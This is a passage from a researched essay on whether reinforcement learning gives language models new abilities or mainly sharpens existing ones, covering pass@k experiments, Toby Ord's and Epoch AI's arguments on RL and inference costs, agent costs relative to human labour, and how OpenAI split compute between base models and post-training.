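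By this stricter measure, a 32B Qwen model trained with RL outperformed its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams at up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the base model needed only a few attempts to solve the problems, and there was no advantage on Minerva.

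Yue and colleagues read some solutions by hand to check whether the base model was guessing. Of the 25 hardest school word problems it solved, it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24. It had done so on five of the six hardest AIME problems it solved, but that sample is too small to settle anything. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming, which is better evidence because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Guessing probably explains part of the AIME result, but not the whole pattern.

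### Longer training

Another reply is that the RL runs were too short. ProRL, a recipe NVIDIA researchers published in 2025, keeps RL going for thousands of steps. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL showed that longer training could extend the range of problems a model can solve.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, compared a ProRL model with its starting model question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave the ProRL model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and its starting model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. Both models solved 2,388 of them and neither solved 793. The ProRL model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175. If the models differed only by chance, those last two counts would be about equal, so the ProRL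 model's net loss of 127 questions is real.

On three kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead over its base model up to the largest number of attempts tested, which suggests that reinforcement learning added some abilities. More often, ProRL made the model much more reliable on puzzles it could already solve. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, it raised the success rate with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model's success rate with one attempt was 28%, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, at 40% to 30%.

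The starting model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1, so it may have had less to gain than an ordinary base model. Longer training also has limits. NVIDIA reports that ProRL's gains diminished after thousands of steps, and that performance stagnated or even began to fall.

### Chances too small to use

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition would make it impossible for RL to add anything because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a language model normally gives every possible text, including every correct solution, a nonzero probability.

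A model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem is of no practical use for it. The model would need about 690,000 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success, and somebody would have to recognise the right answer among the failures. If RL raised the chance to 50%, users would reasonably say that the model had gained an ability. Yue and colleagues accept that success within an astronomically large number of attempts would mean nothing, but their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is useful to a programmer whose automatic tests can find the right answer, but not to someone asking for legal advice, who has no such tests.

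The same limit applies during training. A better base model can therefore help by making a solution common enough to appear in RL rollouts, even if the older base model could in principle have produced it.

### Experiments that control what pretraining contained

Nobody knows exactly which methods an ordinary base model's pretraining data contained. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied RL and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

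On problems of the length seen in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems needed 11 to 14 operations. The base model could solve those training problems only occasionally. This gain is compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings if the standard mathematics benchmarks mostly test material that pretraining had already covered well.

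Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data showed the same arithmetic in a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. These examples needed only two operations. When they made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to the new setting. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems that needed 20 operations. RL could build long solutions in the new setting, but only after the model had learned the basic steps there in pretraining.

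*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled which methods a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model knew by fine-tuning it on an unfamiliar form of arithmetic. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of steps, which is easiest by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest by working backwards. One version of the model learned only the forward method, another learned only the backward method, and a third learned both but chose between them at random.

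All three models scored about 80% on short problems. After RL on longer ones, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the model that knew both methods reached at least 95%. RL taught that model which method suited which problem, but no new method appeared in any run. Models with equal scores before RL can therefore gain very different amounts from it, because the score doesn't measure how many useful methods a model knows.

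In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the clearest evidence that RL can add new abilities. They pretrained a model on invented rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters. The model then had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts that were not in its pretraining data.

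Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The model also used shortcuts that combine rules. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can turn "bae" directly into "a". The researchers knew every rule, so they could check whether each shortcut was valid. Valid shortcuts became more common than steps that apply a single rule after about 12,500 rounds of training, and the model increasingly reused the ones it had found.

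The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the model could also have earned it with invalid shortcuts. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts produced many such shortcuts because it copied every step, including the bad ones, whereas RL also discouraged steps that were more common in failed attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar expansion of abilities when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After RL, the model found valid short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before RL.

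### How RL changed a model's chess moves

Shen and colleagues, whose chess experiments linked pretraining loss to scores after RL, also examined how RL changed the probability of each legal move. On easy puzzles, it mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's three most likely. On hard puzzles, it more often brought a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that the model was already likely to play.

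If RL only sharpened a model's existing preferences, its effect would resemble raising every move's probability to the same power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With a power of 2, for instance, a 60–40 preference becomes 69–31. For a model with 50 million parameters, the best-fitting power was 1.35, but by the researchers' measure it explained only 17% of the change after 750 steps, so RL was also changing the probabilities more selectively.

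The original model may still have been able to find the newly favoured moves, since a move with a 4% chance turns up in about half of all sets of 16 attempts. RL hardly changed pass@16 for the models larger than 20 million parameters, and using the same compute for more pretraining often raised it more. RL also led the models to consider more alternatives, but not to look further ahead. The chess results are therefore evidence against simple sharpening, but they don't show that RL taught the models much they could never have found without it.

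### Combining existing skills

These experiments support a middle position, that RL combines skills from pretraining into longer procedures which the base model would hardly ever complete. Each view makes different predictions:

| What RL does | Can the base find the solution in many attempts? | Can RL succeed if a necessary skill is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Draws out whole solutions | Yes | No |
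| Combines existing skills | Often not | No |
| Creates new skills | Often not | Yes |

The 32 unsolved string problems are evidence against the view that RL only draws out whole solutions, because the base model knew every rule but in practice couldn't produce the complete procedure. The experiments with new settings and with forward and backward methods are evidence against the idea that RL readily creates missing skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports weak transfer from basic skills to harder tasks that also required an unfamiliar operation.

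*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested both predictions on programs that simulate moving objects. After RL on separate skills, a model solved 60–70% of problems that combined them in new ways, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that involved a qualitatively different kind of motion.

Training a model on separate skills with RL doesn't always teach it to combine them, though. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned individual mathematical skills well through RL but nearly always failed when a problem needed two together. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that skills are easier to combine in code because a program can join two working parts, while the mathematics required a new idea to connect them. How readily a model learns a combination also depends on its structure. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), a model had to combine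 given numbers to reach a target. RL helped it solve puzzles with more numbers and unfamiliar structures, but it learned shallow, balanced calculations before long, lopsided ones.

Sometimes a model combines skills correctly too rarely for RL to start working. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct RL on chains of four text operations stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on combining the operations raised accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%, with half the token budget of the direct run.

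If the middle position is right, a better base model could make RL more valuable by supplying more skills to combine. Ten skills make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, although most pairs may be useless. RL could also keep producing gains on the same base model for some time, because shortcuts it has already built can become parts of longer ones. The base model would still matter, but its score over many attempts wouldn't be a fixed limit on what RL could achieve.

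### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The proofs that AI models found in 2026 show that they can do more than repeat solutions from their training data. In October, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the models could not have copied the proof from their pretraining text.

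But a new proof can combine known techniques in a new way, so it fits the middle position at least as well as the claim that RL creates new skills. It could even fit the view that RL only makes rare successes more common, because when a computer can check proofs, a developer can generate a huge number of attempts and keep the one that works. Pass@k at large $k$ measures how often this approach succeeds.

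The models behind these proofs also had stronger bases and more RL than their predecessors, so we can't tell from the proofs which contributed more. A direct test would compare the same base model with and without its RL, using the same problem, tools and number of attempts. If the base model also found a proof, RL made the discovery easier, but if it failed after a very large number of attempts, RL probably made the discovery possible.

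## What reinforcement learning returns for its cost, and the part played by longer reasoning

Even if RL can build new abilities, it may be an inefficient way to get them. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued this in a series of essays in 2025. He wrote that a long rollout gives a model very little to learn from, and that RL needs far larger increases in compute than inference does for the same gain. He also argued that the first reasoning models improved mainly by writing much longer chains of thought, which users pay for each time they use the model. If he is right, compounding matters less than it seems, because a stronger base model would only increase a small return from RL.

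### How much one grade can teach

Ord set out the first argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). It measures information in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely answers. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model could learn from each token early in pretraining. Once the model knows how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits. Later, when the model can use context to predict the next token, it falls to about 3.

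When a grader marks a rollout simply right or wrong, the model gets at most one bit, however long the rollout was. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the grade is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail grade carries an average of 1 bit of information when the model's success rate is 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%. The model learns little from a grade it could have predicted.

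For a model with 100 billion parameters and a rollout of 10,000 tokens, roughly the length Ord assumes for training in the period of o1, generating the rollout and training on it takes $8N$ operations per token. That is 8e15 FLOP in all, and it yields at most one bit. The same compute would cover about 13,000 tokens of pretraining at 3 bits each, or 40,000 bits, which is 40,000 times as much information. A long software task might need a million tokens, which would raise the ratio to 4 million. Ord's own rougher estimate of the ratio is 1,000 to 1,000,000.

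The comparison overstates pretraining's advantage, because a model can't learn anything from much of the surprise in a text. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.91 after 1e25 FLOP, which is 2.8 bits per token and close to Ord's figure. But 95% of that loss is the formula's constant term, which no amount of scaling removes. By this rough extrapolation, only about 0.13 bits per token would be left to learn, and the ratio for the 10,000-token rollout would shrink from 40,000 to about 1,700, which is still a large gap.

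Bits also differ in value, as Ord acknowledges. Information about whether a solution worked is nearly always relevant to the task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, which is relevant to almost nothing. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index despite a similar pretraining loss, whereas RL would have added almost nothing to o3 if bits measured capability. Longer reasoning explains part of that lead, but o3 learned to use it through RL. Graders can also give partial marks, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from those marks.

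Ord argues that RL succeeds because it teaches a narrow range of skills in depth, whereas pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody selected. DeepMind's game-playing programs became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord therefore expects models with heavy RL to improve less in areas their developers did not train. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues' Qwen models improved at mathematics but hardly changed on code or science.

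The small amount of information RL provides per unit of compute doesn't by itself explain why its returns diminish so quickly. If each bit took 10,000 times as much compute throughout training, a plot of performance against the logarithm of compute would shift to the right but keep its slope. The slope falls only if each bit takes more compute as training goes on, which happens when rollouts get longer. In DeepSeek's training of R1, the average length rose from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That would halve the slope, and developers could avoid some of the loss by keeping rollouts short.

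### RL compute against inference compute

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord compares OpenAI's two charts for o1. Over a roughly hundredfold increase in compute, accuracy on AIME rises from about 20% to 80% in the inference chart and from about 33% to 66% in the RL chart. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Increasing RL compute 10,000 times therefore gives the same gain as increasing inference compute 100 times, and increasing RL compute ten times gives the same gain as using about three times as many thinking tokens.

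A chart from the launch of o3 covers a longer range and agrees fairly well, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL. o3 also matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens after roughly ten times as much RL. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on two other tests. But the GPT-5 comparison adds little support, because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and inferred a tenfold increase over o3 partly from the pattern he was testing.

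The estimate of 10,000 depends on how one reads the charts. A gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL compute implies that going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times the compute, while the o3 chart implies about 7,400. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) raises a bigger problem, that better algorithms can change the slope. It cites an experiment in which an improved RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope would close the whole gap between RL and inference. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL compute when it was such a small part of the total cost.

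Ord extends the rule to pretraining by citing two estimates, one of them from board games, that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. Since each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before, he concludes that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one generation to the next. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds a similar exchange rate between training and inference, with 10 times the training compute worth about 25 times the inference compute.

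That number depends heavily on the slope. If RL were as efficient as inference, the requirement would fall from a million to a thousand. The million is better read as a sign of how inefficient the early recipe was than as a fixed requirement for RL.

Ord emphasises that early RL still delivered good gains for the extra compute because it started from almost nothing. If RL begins at 1% of pretraining compute, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only 9%. Another tenfold increase adds much more compute once RL is a larger share of the total.

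| RL compute relative to pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Total training compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

If RL started from a tiny amount, a 10,000-fold increase is poor evidence either of waste or that developers can repeat it. Ord guessed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026) that RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and that developers could afford another tenfold increase after that. He expected appreciable slowing from 2027. Once RL and inference were no longer as cheap to scale, he expected developers to return partly to pretraining and scale all three together.

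### How much of the early gain came from longer reasoning

Ord's third argument compares two Anthropic models, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first reasoning model. Ord assumes that the newer model was built from the older one. Ord plotted the reasoning model's accuracy against the number of tokens it wrote, and used the plot to estimate its accuracy at the older model's output length. The difference in accuracy between the two models at that length is the gain from RL with inference held fixed. The rest of the improvement came with longer answers, up to about 30 times as long.

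| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data in 2025 and credited RL with about half the gain. They compared the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking turned off, and the newer model still did better. This is good evidence that RL does more than make a model think for longer. But the newer model's answers were still about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's trend implies that doubling the length adds about 6 points on the MATH questions, so some of the improvement they credited to RL should be credited to inference.

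Both calculations split a gain that RL and long reasoning may have produced jointly. Ord has data for three cells of the two-by-two table for compounding: the older model with short answers, the newer model with short answers, and the newer model with long ones. The missing cell is the older model with 30 times as many tokens. If the extra tokens would not have raised the older model's score, then the 28-point gain on MATH needed both RL and the extra tokens. Adding the tokens first and RL second would then credit inference with nothing and RL with all 34 points.

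Ord accepts that RL made long reasoning productive, so the dispute is partly about how to divide credit for the gain between RL and longer reasoning. His order of attribution is useful for predicting users' costs, because a user who wants the full gain has to pay for the tokens, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether RL was necessary.

Anthropic may also have changed the base model between the two releases, or changed parts of post-training other than RL. An improved base would make Ord's estimate of the RL gain at equal length too high, which would strengthen his conclusion. Differences in prompts or test settings could raise or lower the estimate. Longer reasoning probably does account for a large share of the gain for these two models on these tests, but no outsider can repeat the calculation cleanly for later generations, which had much more RL.

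### Whether the cost of long reasoning lasts

Ord sees the recurring cost of thinking tokens as a lasting burden. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that when a model can already do a task, buying more inference is frequently cheaper than buying more RL. But it thinks the expense won't last as long, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year.

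Long reasoning gets cheaper partly because developers can distil a large model's reasoning into a smaller one. Later models can also learn to reason more concisely, as Anthropic's did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and better chips and software reduce the cost of each token. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score that December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold reduction per year.

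Suppose an agent can do a job for \$50,000 when it first becomes possible. At the slower rate, it costs \$10,000 after one year and \$2,000 after two. That is a short wait for many buyers, but it doesn't help a developer who needs the newest capability now, for instance for its own research. Epoch AI also cautions that distilled models tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so the fall in cost may look faster than it is. A model below a certain size may also be unable to work well as a general agent, however well it is taught.

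Distillation also blurs Ord's distinction between training and inference. The tokens a large model generates while working on a hard problem become training data for the next model, so part of the compute counted as inference in one generation also contributes to training the next.

### The cost of an agent and the cost of a person

The newest capabilities might be getting more expensive even if old ones get cheaper. Ord investigated this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), using a METR chart of how agents' time horizons grow with the money spent per task. He divided the cost by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. Every agent has a "sweet spot" where this rate is lowest. Beyond it, extra spending lengthens the horizon by less and less.

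At their most cost-effective, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and \$40 an hour, for o3, compared with \$120 for human software engineers. Their hourly cost rose to \$13 for Grok 4 and \$350 for o3 near the limit of what they could do. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable spending, but he suspected that METR's price estimates for OpenAI's models were too high because they were based on o1's prices.

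In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the cost of running AI agents can rise because they do larger tasks or because they cost more relative to a person doing the same task. Suppose an agent does a one-hour job for \$4 and its successor does an eight-hour job for \$32. The cost has risen eightfold, but so has the cost of hiring a person at \$120 an hour, so both agents cost about 3% as much as the person. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for cases in which that percentage rises. He suspected that most progress in 2025 had kept it low, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, his charts used invented data.

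Ord replied the same day that a good kind and a bad kind of inference scaling probably exist, though he wasn't sure Greenblatt had found the right dividing line. He noted that models with more RL don't beat their predecessors at every budget, since o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 on METR's curves when all three had few tokens. He added that the most economical hourly rate could rise from one model to the next even if the newer model was better at every budget. Greenblatt answered that METR had made the curves by cutting agents off partway through, without telling them to work within a smaller budget. Ord accepted his point that this makes an agent that leaves the final step until late look much worse than it would if it had planned to save money.

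A later analysis on Redwood Research's blog used METR's records to compare actual token costs with the cost of human labor, looking at tasks that each model had completed and that were close to its time horizon. Recent frontier models did such tasks for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that percentage had not risen as horizons grew. The analysis also counted a task as a failure if its token cost exceeded a set fraction of the human cost. Horizons still doubled about every three months, whether the cap was 1/4 or 1/32.

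The analysis also explains why Ord's rates were so much higher. METR fits a single curve to tasks of all lengths, so an agent's successes on four-hour tasks help raise its horizon to, say, 1.6 hours. The agent can reach that horizon only if the spending limit is high enough for the four-hour tasks. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of \$1.29, but it needed a limit of more than \$10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Across the models, Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

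Counting only successes could understate what agents cost, because they may succeed mainly on the easier tasks of a given length. Including failures raised the cost for o1 and o3 but didn't produce an upward trend. If an agent succeeds half the time and failures cost as much as successes, 3% of human cost per attempt becomes 6% per success, plus the cost of checking the work. The token prices are also estimates, because METR's data didn't separate input from output. These errors could hide a trend only if they grew from model to model, and even allowing for them, agents cost far less than humans.

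The Redwood evidence on affordability is therefore considerably better than Ord's. It doesn't refute his other arguments, because AI cost can stay a constant share of human cost even if RL is inefficient and long tasks need many more tokens in total.

### Reasoning beyond the lengths used in training

The gains from longer reasoning also depend on how long a model reasoned during training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that improve with more inference compute only up to the amounts used in training from models that keep improving beyond them. He calls the second case "compute extrapolation". If RL used chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens, only a model with compute extrapolation would improve further with a million.

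A few unusually long training tasks shouldn't decide the matter, so James Tillman sets the boundary, $N$, at the point where tasks using more compute than $N$ account for only 1% of all training compute. ($N$ here is compute per task, not parameters.) He then describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope, $p$, compares actual performance $S$ at compute $C$ with the trend $f$ from below the boundary:

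$$S(C) = f(N) + p\,[f(C) - f(N)]$$

Suppose a model scores 60% at $N$, and its earlier trend predicts 80% at 100 times as much compute. Then $p$ is 0.5 if the model reaches 70% and zero if it stays at 60%.

Tillman counts o1 and R1 among the models limited by the lengths used in training. He thinks developers began to master extrapolation beyond those lengths only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to be easiest in mathematics and computer security, where a model can check its progress. Outsiders have only indirect evidence. MIRI found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every period it examined, and METR's older curves flatten too. But a plateau doesn't show where training stopped, and only developers know how much compute their training tasks used.

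If a test caps compute too low, a model that extrapolates well could look no better than one that doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the cap on agents' compute changes both their measured ability and the apparent pace of progress.

If extrapolation works, it weakens Ord's first argument. A developer could train on rollouts of 100,000 tokens and sell a model that works usefully for a million, getting ten times as many grades per training token as it would from million-token rollouts. But extrapolation would strengthen his point about bills, because users would have reason to buy far more inference. Researchers could also use extrapolation to test for compounding, by giving two base models RL at the same rollout lengths and seeing whether the stronger one keeps improving further beyond those lengths.

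### What a larger base has to save

A larger base model costs more per token, both in RL and in use. On tasks an existing model can already do, it is worth the extra cost only if it needs fewer tokens or succeeds more often. Suppose the existing model writes 10,000 tokens per attempt and solves 20% of its problems, and a program can check the answers. It uses an average of 50,000 tokens per correct answer. A model four times larger, at four times the cost per token, must use fewer than 12,500 to be cheaper. It must therefore solve more than 80% of the problems if its attempts are just as long, or more than 40% if they are half as long.

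The same calculation applies during RL. On hard problems, a better base model can get more information from each grade. If the smaller model solves 5% of them and the larger one 25%, the average grade carries 0.29 bits for the smaller model and 0.81 for the larger, 2.8 times as much. But each token takes four times as much compute with the larger model, so it gets more information per unit of compute only if its rollouts are less than about 70% as long. On easy problems, the larger model can get less information from each grade while still using more compute per token. The average grade carries 0.47 bits for a model that succeeds 90% of the time and a full bit for one that succeeds half the time.

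These examples measure information rather than skill, but they suggest that a larger base model helps most when developers give it harder tasks. MIRI found a similar pattern when models were in use. Larger models gained more from each token on long, difficult tasks, while smaller models gained more on easy ones. MIRI's exchange rate also favours larger training runs for work that needs a lot of reasoning. A tenfold increase in training compute, split evenly between model size and data, makes a model about 3.2 times larger. If the larger model then needs 25 times fewer tokens to reach the same result, it uses about an eighth of the compute to get there.

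If a developer improves a base model through better data or methods instead of size, each token costs the same as before, and any extra gain from RL does not raise the price of using the model. If the base has to be large, the developer can apply RL to it and sell only a smaller model distilled from it. The developer still has to recover the cost of the large base's pretraining and RL, but the base no longer has to be cheap enough to serve to every user.

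## How developers divided training compute after GPT-4.5

After GPT-4.5, OpenAI applied heavy RL to a smaller base model for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop in the GPT series.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Until late 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs \$200 million to pretrain and \$2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would cost another \$400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost only \$4 million. Epoch AI judges that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling the post-training was at least as useful. Even if it had taken ten times the post-training to match three times the pretraining, the extra cost would have been \$18 million.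 The chess experiments also suggest that developers were spending too little on RL, since the best share for RL there was a fifth or more of all compute, far above the roughly 1% that developers spent on post-training.

Epoch AI also estimates that reasoning training lets a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, \$20 million of pretraining and \$2 million of post-training match the original \$202 million model. The tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies by benchmark. The dollar amounts are even less certain, because Epoch AI elsewhere expects GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which it estimates cost about \$500 million.

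RL produced large gains with little compute, which explains how a smaller model could outperform GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the same RL mainly because it lacked time. RL at a new scale needs many trial runs, which take longer and use more compute on a large model. It also needs graded tasks, which people first have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

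This is an outside estimate, since OpenAI has not published the compute for either model. If it is right, GPT-5 is still only weak evidence against compounding, because a company in a hurry would choose the small base even if the large one would eventually have gained more from RL. The comparison also covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about \$5 billion in 2024 to a projected \$9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments.

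### The base models under OpenAI's products

OpenAI rarely says which base model a product uses. The best disclosed evidence comes from the pretraining losses that Pachocki published in November 2026. 机器之心 reports them as 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, 0.902 for o3 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. The simplest explanation for the matching losses is that o1 is GPT-4o's base with reasoning training added, though two different base models could have the same loss by coincidence. The figures also make it very unlikely that the o3 on OpenAI's chart used GPT-4.5's base.

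Before those figures came out, AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* had inferred how the models were related from their public knowledge cutoffs and prices. A knowledge cutoff is the date at which a base model's training text ends, so a reasoning model with a different cutoff probably has a different base. Prices give a rough idea of size, because larger models cost more to run. Using this method, it identified two models called o3, one that OpenAI showed in December 2024 and another that it released in April 2025 with noticeably different scores.

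Outsiders rely mostly on estimates and rumour for GPT-5 and later models. *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, collects many of the rumours.

| Model | Probable base | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | GPT-4o | Disclosed losses match; AI Futures Project had inferred the same |
| o3, December 2024 version | GPT-4o, perhaps a newer version | Inference |
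| o3, April 2025 version | GPT-4.1 | Inference from cutoff and price |
| o4-mini | GPT-4.1 mini | Inference from cutoff and price |
| GPT-5 | Smaller than GPT-4.5, from GPT-4o's era | Epoch AI's estimate for the size, rumour for the era |
| GPT-5.5 | Either GPT-4o's era or a newer base | Conflicting evidence |
| GPT-6 | A new and much larger base | Disclosed hardware, rumoured size |

The losses can't confirm that the released o3 came from GPT-4.1, because a loss of 0.902 would fit either GPT-4.1 or a slightly improved GPT-4o. The distinction matters when comparing o1 and o3 to measure the effect of more RL, though the two base models were evidently close in strength.

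AI Futures Project expected OpenAI to build GPT-5 by heavily post-training GPT-4.5 or a new base model of similar size. It forecast a training budget of about \$2 billion, or 1e27 FLOP, and reasoned that OpenAI would choose the base according to the share of compute it wanted for post-training. With 20% for post-training, OpenAI could afford a base two to three times larger than GPT-4.5. With 50%, it would likely use GPT-4.5 itself, and with 90%, a smaller model distilled from GPT-4.5. If Epoch AI is right about GPT-5's compute, this forecast was very inaccurate, and the practical difficulty of RL on a large base mattered more than the budget.

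According to 新智元, every model from o1 to GPT-5.5 used a base from GPT-4o's era, because OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a new frontier model since May 2024. The claim excludes GPT-4.5, which the article seems to treat as a failed attempt. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published losses. Cotra and Denain found that these fell much faster from about February 2026, months before GPT-6, so some of the GPT-5 models released in 2026 probably had newer bases.

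### Why it is hard to scale both at once

Rollouts from a larger model take more compute, but the added time can be a bigger obstacle. Suppose an RL run needs 1,000 updates, and each waits for a new batch of software tasks that take 93 minutes, the median Microsoft AI reported. The run would last 65 days. If a larger model writes at half the speed, and writing takes up most of each rollout, the run would last about four months. Extra chips allow more rollouts in parallel but do little to speed up each one. Developers can start new rollouts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns partly from rollouts by an older version of itself.

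Chip memory limits the size of model a developer can run at a reasonable speed. Chips have to read the parameters from memory to generate each token, so the whole model should fit on a group of chips with very fast connections between them. Nvidia's older eight-chip servers have between 0.64 and 1.44 terabytes of memory, while its newer 72-chip racks have 14 terabytes (GB200) or 20 terabytes (GB300). At one byte per parameter, a 6-trillion-parameter model takes up 6 terabytes. The rack's remaining memory has to hold the running record of every conversation or rollout in progress.

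Google's TPU chips come in much larger groups. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI* describes groups of 9,216 chips with 192 gigabytes each, more than 100 times the memory of a GB200 rack. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that OpenAI, xAI and Meta would need TPUs or another alternative to serve models with tens of trillions of parameters between 2026 and 2028. It adds that slow generation may be acceptable for RL even where users would not tolerate it. A developer could then train a very large model for its own use and to teach smaller ones, if it could wait for the rollouts.

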